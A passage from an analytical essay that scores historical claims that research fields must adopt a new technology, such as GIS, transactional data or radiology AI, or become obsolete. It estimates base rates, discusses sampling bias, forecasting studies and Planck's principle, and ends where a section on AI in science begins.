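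Friedman's claim was wrong in 2007 and Breiman's in 2011, because most academic statisticians had not yet changed their methods. Both claims are half right in December 2026. Machine learning is now an ordinary part of statistical research and teaching, but it is debatable whether most leading work depends on it. Statisticians who prove theorems about traditional models still get jobs and publish in journals. Friedman was closer to right about influence, since computer scientists led most of the growth he wanted statisticians to share.

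### Geographers and digital maps

A *geographic information system* (GIS) stores facts by location and combines them in layers. A planner can lay a map of flood zones over a map of addresses to list the houses at risk. Geographers were divided about the technology. In *A View on the GIS crisis in Geography*, Openshaw (1991) complained that some geographers thought their field would do better without GIS, and predicted that the two groups could not stay apart for long.

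Stan Openshaw's subtitle promised to use GIS to put Humpty Dumpty back together again. Humpty Dumpty was geography, which had split into specialisms with little in common, from river flow to urban poverty. Openshaw suggested that with GIS, the same geographer could study river networks on Mars one day and cancer in Bristol the next. Other advocates thought GIS would rescue geography from its weak position in universities and public policy. Advocates mostly implied, rather than stated, that geography would remain fragmented and marginal without GIS.

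Critics found the enthusiasm almost evangelical. *Tool or Science?* (1997) describes opinions of GIS that ranged from savior to "non-intellectual expertise". A more substantial objection was that GIS users rarely asked who had drawn up the categories on their maps, or why. Openshaw knew part of this problem well, because in 1979 he and Peter Taylor had shown that they could get almost any correlation between voting and age in Iowa by changing how they grouped the state's 99 counties. A GIS makes such a correlation easy to calculate, but its users still have to choose a sensible grouping.

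GIS spread widely, but much of the growth was outside geography. Openshaw himself argued in 1996 that most applications had very little to do with what geographers generally did. For example, a water company's use of GIS to map its pipes doesn't bring physical and human geographers closer together.

Geography departments teach GIS routinely, and many physical geographers could hardly work without it. But much of human geography still relies on interviews, archives and social theory, and researchers who work this way have no trouble publishing. The claim would be true only if most of the field's leading work depended on GIS, so it was wrong in 2001 and is still wrong in December 2026. It would be half right if it had concerned only mapping and spatial analysis.

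### Sociologists and commercial data

In *The Coming Crisis of Empirical Sociology* (2007), the British sociologists Mike Savage and Roger Burrows argued that sociologists owed their standing as experts largely to the sample survey and the in-depth interview. Companies were now collecting *transactional data*, the records that people leave behind when they shop, telephone or travel. A telephone company could study social networks from every call its customers made, while sociologists depended on people answering questionnaires. Savage and Burrows called the survey and the interview "increasingly dated research methods" that were unlikely to support the profession's authority in coming decades.

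This claim differs from most adoption claims because somebody else owned the technology. A historian in 1968 could learn to program, but a sociologist couldn't get a telephone company's records just by choosing to. Savage and Burrows therefore wanted sociologists to study how companies and governments gather and use such data, and to rethink their own methods.

The pair looked back on the article in *After the Crisis?* (2014). When they wrote it, almost nobody was searching the internet for "big data". To their surprise, the article had become one of the most cited sociology papers of the decade. They used the Great British Class Survey, which Savage and colleagues had run with the BBC, as an example. About 161,000 people accepted the BBC's public invitation to answer questions online about their income, friends and tastes.

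If those people had been chosen at random, the margin of error on a percentage would have been tiny. A rough formula is

margin of error ≈ 1 / √(number of people)

which gives about 0.25 percentage points. But the people who chose to answer were unusually well educated, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. The researchers therefore also commissioned an ordinary face-to-face survey of 1,026 people, with a margin of about three points, to find out what the country as a whole looked like. Transactional data have a similar weakness, since a supermarket's records cover only the people who shop there and don't explain why they do.

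"Coming decades" is not a deadline, so the usual ten years apply. The claim was wrong in 2017 and remains wrong in December 2026, because sociologists still do much of their leading work with surveys and interviews. Savage and Burrows could reasonably ask for more time. Surveys have become harder to run as fewer people agree to answer them, and companies study society on a scale that no university can match. But so far those companies have only added competition from outside universities, and academic sociologists can still publish work that uses the older methods.

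### Radiologists and image recognition

The best-known recent claim of this kind came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later earned a Nobel Prize. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The advice made sense if the forecast was right, because American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, and those who started in 2016 would have qualified just as deep learning overtook them.

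The networks did become good at recognizing disease in images. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. Yet demand for radiologists grew. Mousa reported that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists and its radiology staff had grown 55% since Hinton's remark.

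One reason is that radiologists do more than read images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which reading took up 36% of radiologists' time. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day. A 22% increase in scans would use up that time if the other work grew in proportion (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22). Faster and cheaper reading also gives doctors a reason to order more scans.

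Other obstacles had little to do with test accuracy. Many programs look for only one condition in one kind of scan, and some perform worse on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data. Hospitals and insurers also want a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By the scoring rule, his claim was wrong at five years. At ten years it was half right at best, because many hospitals use AI to help read scans but still compete to hire people who can read them without it.

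## How often the claims came true

None of the claims about the eleven research fields has come fully true. Most were right that the field would come to rely on the technology, although two of those predictions came true only after the deadline.

The table gives one claim per field, although mathematics and statistics each had two. Friedman's claim represents statistics because it came before Breiman's. Horgan's represents mathematics because it covered computer proof in general, whereas Zeilberger's was about giving up certainty. Where the author set no deadline, the year in brackets is the ten-year limit.

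| Field | Technology | Year | Deadline | Verdict at deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Numerical prediction | 1956 | None (1966) | Half right | Half right |
| History | Computer programming | 1968 | None (1978) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Aerodynamics | Computed airflow | 1975 | 1985 | Half right | Half right |
| Biology | Sequence databases | 1991 | 2000 | Half right | Half right |
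| Geography | Geographic information systems | 1991 | None (2001) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mathematics | Computer proof | 1993 | None (2003) | Wrong | Half right |
| Statistics | Computing and data mining | 1997 | None (2007) | Wrong | Half right |
| Drug discovery | Combinatorial chemistry | 1998 | None (2008) | Half right | Half right |
| Taxonomy | DNA barcodes | 2003 | None (2013) | Half right | Half right |
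| Sociology | Transactional data | 2007 | None (2017) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Language research | Deep learning | 2015 | None (2025) | Half right | Half right |

Six of the eleven claims were half right at their deadlines, and eight were half right by December 2026, because the predicted adoption had happened. The rest were wrong, and the predicted penalty had not happened in any of the eleven cases. Including Zeilberger's and Breiman's claims would make the adoption count six of thirteen at the deadline and nine of thirteen in December 2026.

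### From a count to a base rate

Zero successes in eleven cases doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. A common way to allow for a small sample is to start from a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the count. With k successes in n cases, the estimate is then

estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty, is √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / (n + 3)).

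| What counts as success | Successes in 11 | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves true, at either date | 0 | 1/13, or 8% | 7 points |
| Adoption half true at the deadline | 6 | 7/13, or 54% | 13 points |
| Adoption half true by December 2026 | 8 | 9/13, or 69% | 12 points |

On the same assumptions, the true rate for whole claims has a 95% chance of being below 22%. Counting "half right" as success raises the estimate from 8% to 54% at the deadline, or to 69% by December 2026.

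Leaving out two cases makes less difference. The estimate for adoption at the deadline falls to 45% without two of the half-right claims and rises to 64% without two of the wrong ones. The estimate for whole claims becomes 1/11, or 9%, whichever two are left out. Some verdicts were also close. If a stricter judge marked the claims about aerodynamics in 1985 and taxonomy in 2013 as wrong, the prediction of adoption would have come true in four of eleven cases, and the estimate would be 5/13, or 38%.

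How the wording of the claims is interpreted affects the result more than either change. On a generous reading, five more claims could count as fully true by December 2026. For example, the penalty for historians might apply only to those who refuse to use a computer at all, and Gilbert might have meant only biologists who study genes. The claims about weather forecasting, aerodynamics and language research can be read just as generously. Counting all five as true would bring the total to 6/13, or 46%. But this gives each claim its most favorable meaning after the fact, so 46% is better treated as an upper limit than as an alternative estimate.

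These calculations also treat the cases as independent, which they are not. Nine of the eleven claims are mainly about computers or the data that computers hold, and the exceptions are drug discovery and taxonomy. If computers had stopped improving in 1970, most of the nine would have failed together. The two verdicts that improved after the deadline, in mathematics and statistics, both improved largely because of machine learning. A standard formula shows how much such links reduce the information in a sample:

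effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Nobody knows the correlation between the outcomes of these claims. If it were 0.2, the eleven cases would provide as much information as about four independent ones (11 / 3), and the standard deviation for adoption at the deadline would rise from 13 points to about 19.

### Which claims people remember

A bigger problem is that these claims are not a random sample. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with supporters citing a few forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing a few that failed badly.

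The effect of selective memory is easy to calculate if its strength is known. Suppose that 40 published claims came true and 60 failed, and that people remember one in ten of the successes but one in five of the failures. They will remember 4 successes and 12 failures, odds of 4 to 12. Since failures were twice as likely to be remembered, multiplying the odds by two gives 8 to 12, which is the true ratio of 40 to 60. In general,

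true odds = r × observed odds

where r is how many times as likely people are to remember a failure as a success. For adoption at the deadline, the observed odds are 6 to 5. With r = 2 they become 12 to 5, a rate of 71%. If successes are twice as likely to be remembered, r is 1/2 and the rate is 38%.

There are good reasons to expect bias in each direction. People enjoy quoting failed forecasts, and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is famous largely because hospitals kept hiring them. A fulfilled claim may seem too obvious to quote. If someone warned astronomers in 1980 that they would have to give up photographic plates for electronic detectors, the warning would probably count as right today, but few people would have reason to repeat it. The table may therefore be missing fully successful claims.

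On the other hand, people give credit to authors who turned out to be right, and they tend to forget claims about failed technologies along with the technologies. All eleven technologies in the table are still in use in some form, and a fair sample would surely include some that are not. This second bias seems stronger for the adoption half of each claim, so the true rate is probably below 54%.

Multiplying odds of 0 to 11 by any r still gives zero, so the formula can't correct the rate for whole claims. But we can calculate how likely a sample with no full successes would be at a given true rate. If 30% of all adoption claims came fully true and people remembered all claims equally well, a sample of eleven would contain no full successes about 2% of the time (0.7¹¹). If people were twice as likely to remember claims that didn't come fully true, only 0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or 18%, of remembered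 claims would be full successes, and a sample of eleven would contain none about 12% of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence that fewer than half of such claims come fully true, but weaker evidence against a rate of 20% or 30%.

### How to draw a fair sample

Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, argue that historians and philosophers of science rely too heavily on hand-picked cases. There are tens of thousands of episodes to choose from, so even something that happens in 1% of them will have hundreds of examples. They recommend random sampling for any question about how often something happens, and think the samples may not need to be as large as people suppose.

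In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tested the common view that most scientific theories end up discarded. Supporters usually cite the philosopher Larry Laudan's 1981 list of twelve abandoned theories and entities. Mizrahi searched two science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries, and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 32 of the 40, had abandoned three, and disagreed about five.

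Random sampling kept Mizrahi from choosing convenient examples, but it couldn't correct a bias in the books. A dictionary of chemistry mostly defines things chemists still believe in, though it may include phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning released. A fair sample of adoption claims would have to come from a source whose contents don't depend on how the claims turned out.

Presidential addresses to scholarly societies and editorials in leading journals would be suitable sources, because they appear before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could collect all those from 1950 to 2015, search them for phrases such as "left behind" or "become obsolete" near the name of a technology, and draw passages at random from the results. One group would decide from the wording alone whether each passage was an adoption claim, and write down what would make each half of the claim true.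 A second group would find out what happened. About 100 independent claims would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated rate to 5 percentage points if the rate were near 50%.

The sample would also need a comparison group. Faust and Meehl suggest sorting episodes into a two-by-two table of good and bad methods against good and bad outcomes. Here the table would compare whether anyone had issued a warning with whether the field had adopted the technology. If fields took up 60% of the technologies they were warned about and 60% of comparable ones that nobody had mentioned, the warnings would not help predict adoption.

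A search like this would still miss many claims. Le Roy Ladurie wrote for a news magazine, and Lawrence made the remark about language research at a workshop. The search could have found Lawrence's remark only because Manning repeated it in an article based on a presidential address, and even then only if the list of phrases included words such as "flattened".

### How other technology forecasts have done

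Researchers have scored large collections of technology forecasts, though not adoption claims in particular. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when something would happen, while forecasts from experts were the most likely to come true eventually. The claims about mathematics and statistics fit that pattern, since experts or the people who interviewed them predicted the adoption correctly but expected it too soon.

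Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including a 1964 report by the think tank RAND and *Limits to Growth*. Analysts could establish the outcome of 435 forecasts, and 152 of those (35%) had come true close enough to the predicted date to count. The rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic ones.

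Mullins found that forecasts were no less accurate at longer horizons. Those for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for those exactly ten years ahead. But the study, like the earlier one, allowed a margin of error of 30% of the horizon. This gives longer forecasts more years of leeway, which may have hidden some loss of accuracy.

In 1967, two futurists called 100 innovations very likely. Albright (2002) reports in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that a panel considered fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. By contrast, Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.76 for their 81 military forecasts.

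| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event happened within 30% of the horizon from the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | The same, or within the forecast's own range of dates | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology existed by the target year 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

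Much of the gap between 14% and 0.76 probably comes from what each study counted as success. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if any technologically developed country had a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental version in use. They ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and whether a war breaks out. They also removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made". Adoption claims have to meet a much stricter standard. If the half-right claims among the eleven in the table each earned half a point, the average for all eleven would be 0.27 at the deadline and 0.36 in December 2026.

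The adoption half of the claim came true in six of eleven cases, a higher rate than the 38–39% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of up to ten years. This doesn't show that the claimants were better forecasters, because most of their technologies already existed when they wrote, and adoption could come at any time before the deadline.

Their subject may also have been easier to forecast. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for information technology but 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armor. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily cheaper and more capable, which would have helped them predict that computers would spread.

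Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much from any of these collections. Many forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom say how confident they are, and someone who is right half the time deserves more trust if they claimed 50% confidence than if they claimed 90%. The studies also rarely compare the forecasts with a convincing baseline, such as a continuation of past trends, to show how hard they were to make. Differences in success rates between forecasting methods may also have causes other than the methods themselves. In Mullins's study, only 16% of expert forecasts succeeded, but all except one of those with known outcomes came from the 1964 RAND report.

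### Do past cases support such inferences at all?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar use of past cases. Scientific realists believe that well-confirmed theories are roughly true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle (the *no-miracles argument*). Their opponents reply with the *pessimistic induction*, which holds that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful theories of the past turned out to be. Laudan guessed that there were half a dozen such theories for every one that held up.

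Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that both sides of the debate over scientific realism ignore base rates. They compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Similarly, if true theories are rare, most successful theories could be false even if success is a good test of truth, and nobody knows what share of theories are true.

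The pessimistic induction also generalizes from past theories to present ones. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. Even random draws are evidence about the first urn only if both urns have the same mix. Magnus and Callender also doubt that theories can be counted neutrally, and ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were.

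Several philosophers have defended the no-miracles argument. Devitt (2019), in *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, replies that realists defend only well-established theories, so the base rate among all current theories is irrelevant. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the medical comparison assumes random sampling, but theories don't come to attention that way.

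Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, accept the criticism for an argument about a single theory but not for one about a whole field's rate of success. If false theories succeed with a probability of at most k, then a field's overall rate of success can't exceed the share of true theories plus k. Rearranged, this gives

share of true theories ≥ rate of success − k

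Suppose 40% of the theories tested in a field succeed, and false theories succeed at most 5% of the time. Then at least 35% of the theories tested must be true. At most 65% are false, so false theories that succeed make up no more than 0.05 × 0.65, or about 3%, of all the theories tested. At least 92% of the successful theories are therefore true. This calculation doesn't require guessing how common true theories are, but it does require a count of successes and failures, and someone has to decide what to include.

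Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, discusses an objection by Florian Boge. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had been fairly successful, Boge asks, why should anyone expect the same of a newcomer merely because the newcomer also talks about the weather? Whether the newcomer shared their methods and beliefs would matter more. Nyström argues that the objection doesn't defeat Dawid and Hartmann's reasoning, but accepts that in a small sample the conclusion depends strongly on what people believed beforehand.

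The most serious of these problems is that nobody can independently check whether a theory is true. Adoption claims avoid it because anyone can find out whether, for example, historians learned to program. Magnus and Callender accept statistical arguments when there is such an independent way to establish the base rate. Their other objections still apply, since counting claims involves arbitrary choices, such as whether to count mathematics in 1993 as one claim or two, and a claim about AI in 2026 may not belong to the same population as one about mainframes in 1968.

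With only eleven cases, the estimate also depends heavily on prior beliefs. The uniform prior gives 8% for whole claims. A reader whose earlier experience amounted to ten successes in twenty cases would get 10/31, or 32%, from the same record. If a hundred cases had produced no successes, the two estimates would be 1% and 8%, and the disagreement would matter much less.

In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff argues that pessimistic conclusions from the history of science are more defensible when they are local. For example, a conclusion about medical research could be drawn from that field's own record of unreliable findings. Adoption claims could also be grouped by subject, but the groups would be very small. The adoption half came true by the deadline in four of the nine claims about computers and their data, which gives an estimate of 5/11, or 45%. In both claims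 about laboratory methods, the adoption half came true and the other half did not, which gives an estimate of 3/4, or 75%, for adoption, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

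## What separated the claims that came true from the rest

No claim in the record came fully true, so the most useful comparison is between fields that took up the technology on time, fields that took it up late, and fields that still haven't. Five features might explain the difference:

- whether the technology eased the field's binding constraint
- whether anyone could check its output cheaply and reliably
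- whether researchers still needed the old method to validate the new one
- whether the field could change its questions to suit the tool
- whether the claimant had built or sold the technology

The grades in the table reflect the technology as it stood in the first ten years or so after each claim. This matters most for mathematics, where AI only recently removed the labor that had held back formal proof.

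| Field | Adoption | Eased the constraint | Checkable output | Old method needed to validate | Questions could change | Claimant built or sold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | On time | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Language research | On time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aerodynamics | On time | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biology | On time | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
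| Taxonomy | On time | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Drug discovery | On time | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Statistics | Late | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics | Late | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| History | Not yet | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geography | Not yet | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Sociology | Not yet | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In six of the eleven fields, the technology at least partly eased the field's main constraint. Weather forecasting is the clearest case, because Bjerknes had explained what to calculate in 1904 but for decades nobody could calculate it fast enough. Five of the six fields adopted the technology on time, and statistics adopted it late. Among the five fields where the technology didn't ease the main constraint, only drug discovery adopted it on time. A field can evidently adopt a technology that doesn't address its main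 problem, but it may gain little, as drug companies found with their compound libraries.

Adoption lined up even more closely with whether a field's output could be checked. By December 2026 all eight fields with at least partly checkable output had adopted the technology, and the other three, history, geography and sociology, had not. Forecasters who doubted the computer could compare its forecast with the next day's weather. Historians had no such test for a statistical study of slavery and had to argue about what the numbers meant. But those three fields also differ from most of the others in subject matter, training and funding, and any of these could be the real cause.

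Whether a field still needed its old method better explains whether that method survived than whether the field adopted the new one. Aerodynamicists kept wind tunnels partly to check their calculations of turbulent flow, and taxonomists need correctly identified specimens before they can match a DNA barcode to anything. When researchers could check the new method without the old one, they sometimes dropped the old one, as language researchers did with hand-built features. Mathematicians kept theirs because they still want proofs they can understand.

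Being free to change its research questions did not make a field more likely to adopt a new technology. Language researchers used that freedom to drop intermediate tasks that neural networks had made unnecessary, but historians used it to move away from counting and toward culture and belief. Weather forecasters could not change their main question, because the public would still want forecasts, yet they adopted the computer.

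The last column shows that claims from people close to the technology came true more often than the others. This is surprising, because people with an interest in promoting a technology would seem less trustworthy. Cressman, Time's source on computer forecasting, ran the American computing unit, and Hebert had developed DNA barcoding. People who build a tool may know better than outsiders what it can do, and they also work to get it adopted.

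### Why the table proves little

Someone who chooses features after learning the outcomes can usually find some that fit, and the grades have the same weakness. For example, a reader could argue that geographers can check a computer map of flood zones against the next flood. If geography's grade were changed to "partly", checkable output would no longer perfectly separate the claims that came true from the rest.

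Chance could also produce patterns this strong. There are 462 ways to choose which six of the eleven fields adopted on time. In 31 of them, at least five of the six fields with an eased constraint would be among those chosen, so a feature with no influence would do this well about 7% of the time. If all five features were irrelevant and independent, and each had this chance of looking impressive, the probability that at least one would do so is

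1 − (1 − 31/462)⁵ ≈ 0.29

or 29%, even before allowing for the freedom to choose the features.

The first and last features also overlap. If "partly" counts as "yes", the technology eased the field's constraint in exactly the cases where the claimant was close to the technology, so we can't tell from these eleven cases which feature mattered. Perhaps neither did, or perhaps people tend to build tools for bottlenecks they know well. Separating the two features requires evidence that was collected for some reason other than a famous prediction.

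### Computers at 184 universities

In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced 2,200 installations of early computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970 and linked them to the universities' publications. The sample includes all the most research-intensive universities of the period, whether or not anyone there had made predictions about computing.

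Universities got their first computers at very different times, often because of money, so for several years similar researchers had very different access to computing. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951. New York University acquired one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, but the University of Chicago didn't get the same model until a manufacturer donated one in May 1958. Researchers generally couldn't borrow time elsewhere. Aldighieri and Malpassi quote a 1965 grant proposal from Oregon State University, whose staff had traveled to Los Angeles to debug their programs.

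To find out which subjects had most needed computing, Aldighieri and Malpassi measured the share of papers from 1940 to 1944 that contained terms connected with hand calculation, mechanical calculators and numerical methods. This share indicates how heavily a subject relied on calculation before digital computers existed. A subject that was booming in the 1960s for some other reason would probably also have used more computers, so computer use in that decade would have been a misleading measure. A later boom can't have affected the wartime share. The share predicted later computer use well, accounting for 72% of the variation among 26 broad fields and 36% among 252 narrower subfields.

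The main comparison, a *triple difference*, looks at changes over time, between subjects and between universities. Suppose that a university gets a computer, and over the next ten years its calculation-heavy subfields publish 60% more papers while its calculation-light ones publish 30% more. At a similar university still waiting for a computer, the heavy subfields grow by 25% and the light ones by 10%. With these invented numbers, the estimated effect is

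(60 − 30) − (25 − 10) = 15 percentage points

If the first university became richer, both its calculation-heavy and calculation-light subfields should have grown, so the subtraction inside the first bracket removes most of that effect. If calculation-heavy subjects were growing quickly across the country, they should have grown at the waiting university too, so subtracting the second bracket removes that growth. The estimate can still be wrong if something helped only calculation-heavy subjects and only at universities that had just installed a computer, such as hiring a large physics group along with the machine.

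Ten years after computers were installed, publications in the physical science subfields that used them more heavily had risen by about 15% relative to those that used them less, and citations per paper had risen by about 22%. In the social sciences, the figures were 10% and 32%. If computers had only made routine papers easier to produce, citations per paper should have fallen.

Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimated the change in each subfield separately. Publications rose by about 31% in subfields near the 90th percentile of wartime calculation and by 17% in those near the 10th. Citations per paper rose by 51% and 24% respectively. These estimates do not include the comparison between subjects, so some of the 17% may reflect general growth at universities that could get a computer. But subfields with little use for a computer still grew, which is some evidence against the claim that fields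 become obsolete if they don't adopt a new technology.

Computers appeared in published research as soon as universities installed them. By the tenth year, a university was publishing about 25 additional papers a year that used or mentioned computers, or roughly 10% of its average output. That share somewhat overstates real use, because a language model that sorted a separate set of such papers classed 63% as using the computer as a tool and 29% as other mentions, usually in passing. A 1955 claim that all American scientists must adopt computing or become obsolete would have been far from true about adoption in 1965, though the same claim about numerical analysis might well have come true.

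Benefits came within years rather than decades where scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate. Many of the new results came from old ideas. Physicists had written down the equations for plasma, a gas of charged particles, long before anyone could solve them. In 1929 Paul Dirac called the quantum mechanical equations for chemistry "too complicated to be soluble", and chemists began solving them on computers in the 1950s. The reference lists of computer papers fit this pattern. They cited mostly recent work, but their oldest reference was on average 1.3 years older than in comparable papers, and they tended to cite work that other researchers had long neglected.

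Research questions and methods also changed after installation. A larger share of papers covered simulation and the development of methods, and a smaller share relied on observation or experiment, although the number of those papers still rose. The fourth feature therefore played a modest role, but it mostly followed adoption.

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that who gains from a new research tool, including AI, depends less on who adapts fastest than on whose constraint the tool happens to ease. Their evidence about constraints is strong, because the gains increased steadily with a measure fixed before the technology existed. Their evidence about speed is weaker. They found that early and late adopters looked similar, and that adopters as a group received 4.3 times as many citations as other researchers after adjustment for field, university and number of papers. But adopters were already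 ahead, by a smaller margin, before their universities had computers, so computing can't explain their whole advantage.

The study covers one country and one technology that succeeded, so it can't show how often a field adopts a tool that turns out to be useless. Direct documents date only 74% of the installations, and for the rest Aldighieri and Malpassi used the date of the first survey that listed the machine. Only about a tenth of the papers from 1940 to 1970 in their main database list the researchers' institutions. The results for the life and health sciences were too noisy to interpret, partly because wartime calculation predicted computer use poorly in those fields. Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so there is no comparison group of universities that never got one.

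### Who pays when a field changes

A field can adopt a technology by *conversion*, when its existing researchers learn to use it, or by *replacement*, when newcomers who already use it take the place of those who don't. Adoption claims are usually warnings to established researchers to convert before they are replaced.

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new theory seldom wins over the scientists who oppose it, and prevails only once they have died and younger scientists have learned it from the start. Later writers often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time" and call it *Planck's principle*.

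In a field that stays the same size, newcomers replace existing researchers slowly. If careers last 35 years, about 10/35 of researchers, or 29%, will leave in a decade. Even if every newcomer used the new technology, most of the field wouldn't be using it after ten years unless some existing researchers switched. Newcomers can become a majority sooner if the field grows. One of the main language conferences published four times as many papers in 2024 as in 2015, so if the number of authors grew equally fast, at least three-quarters of the 2024 authors had arrived since 2015. But neural terms were already the most frequent in the field's papers by 2015, before most of that growth, which suggests that many established researchers had already switched.

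In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle, the idea that a new theory prevails as its opponents die, on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. A large majority had accepted evolution by 1869, without waiting for its opponents to die. Among them, age had no relation to how quickly they accepted it. The few who still held out were almost ten years older on average, which partly supports Planck's principle.

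A second test concerned cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics in history, which some historians in this record refused to adopt. Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, found that older scholars were somewhat less likely to accept it, but that year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance.

Older researchers are sometimes the first to accept a new idea. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* describes the evidence for Planck's principle as mixed. It cites a study of 96 North American earth scientists in which older geologists were more willing than younger ones to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. This was probably because they had secure jobs and could support an unpopular idea at less risk. Before 1966, when most geologists still rejected the theory, its few supporters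 were much further into their careers than its opponents. As opinion shifted, the difference narrowed and then reversed.

In biomedicine, by contrast, younger researchers build on new ideas more often than older ones, according to *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*. Papers were most likely to do so when they had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in that field usually heads the laboratory. This combines conversion and replacement, since the newcomer can bring the new technique into an established group.

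The deaths of eminent scientists provide a more direct test of whether established scientists hold back a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

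After a leading scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by that person's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number that later ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised to find that the new leaders came from other fields and drew on a different literature, rather than being the dead scientist's rivals within the subfield.

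Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on that person's own subject. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that eminent scientists had been blocking them from grants and journals. Gatekeeping did appear to matter after the death, since fewer outsiders entered subfields where the dead scientist's close collaborators could influence funding or publication. This suggests that position matters as well as age, a view also found in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025).

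These subfields were changing through ordinary research, and nobody had told their researchers to adopt a particular technology. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organized differently from the life sciences. Still, the study shows that newcomers can redirect a subject even when its existing researchers haven't changed their minds. The dead scientist's collaborators lost out, though their methods may have been up to date.

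If replacement happens mainly through hiring, established researchers may never face the penalty that an adoption claim threatens. A professor with a permanent post can keep working in the old way until retirement, when the department can appoint someone with different skills. The penalty falls instead on the professor's students, who have to find jobs after training in the old method. It can take decades to appear, and a count of dismissals would miss it.

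Economic history shows how hard it can be to judge whether such a claim came true. Diebolt and Haupert (2021) write that cliometrics has either taken over economic history or made itself redundant, depending on one's point of view. Historians who ignored it mostly kept their jobs, but a young historian who wants to study past wages or harvests now has to compete with people trained as economists.

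## Claims about AI in science today

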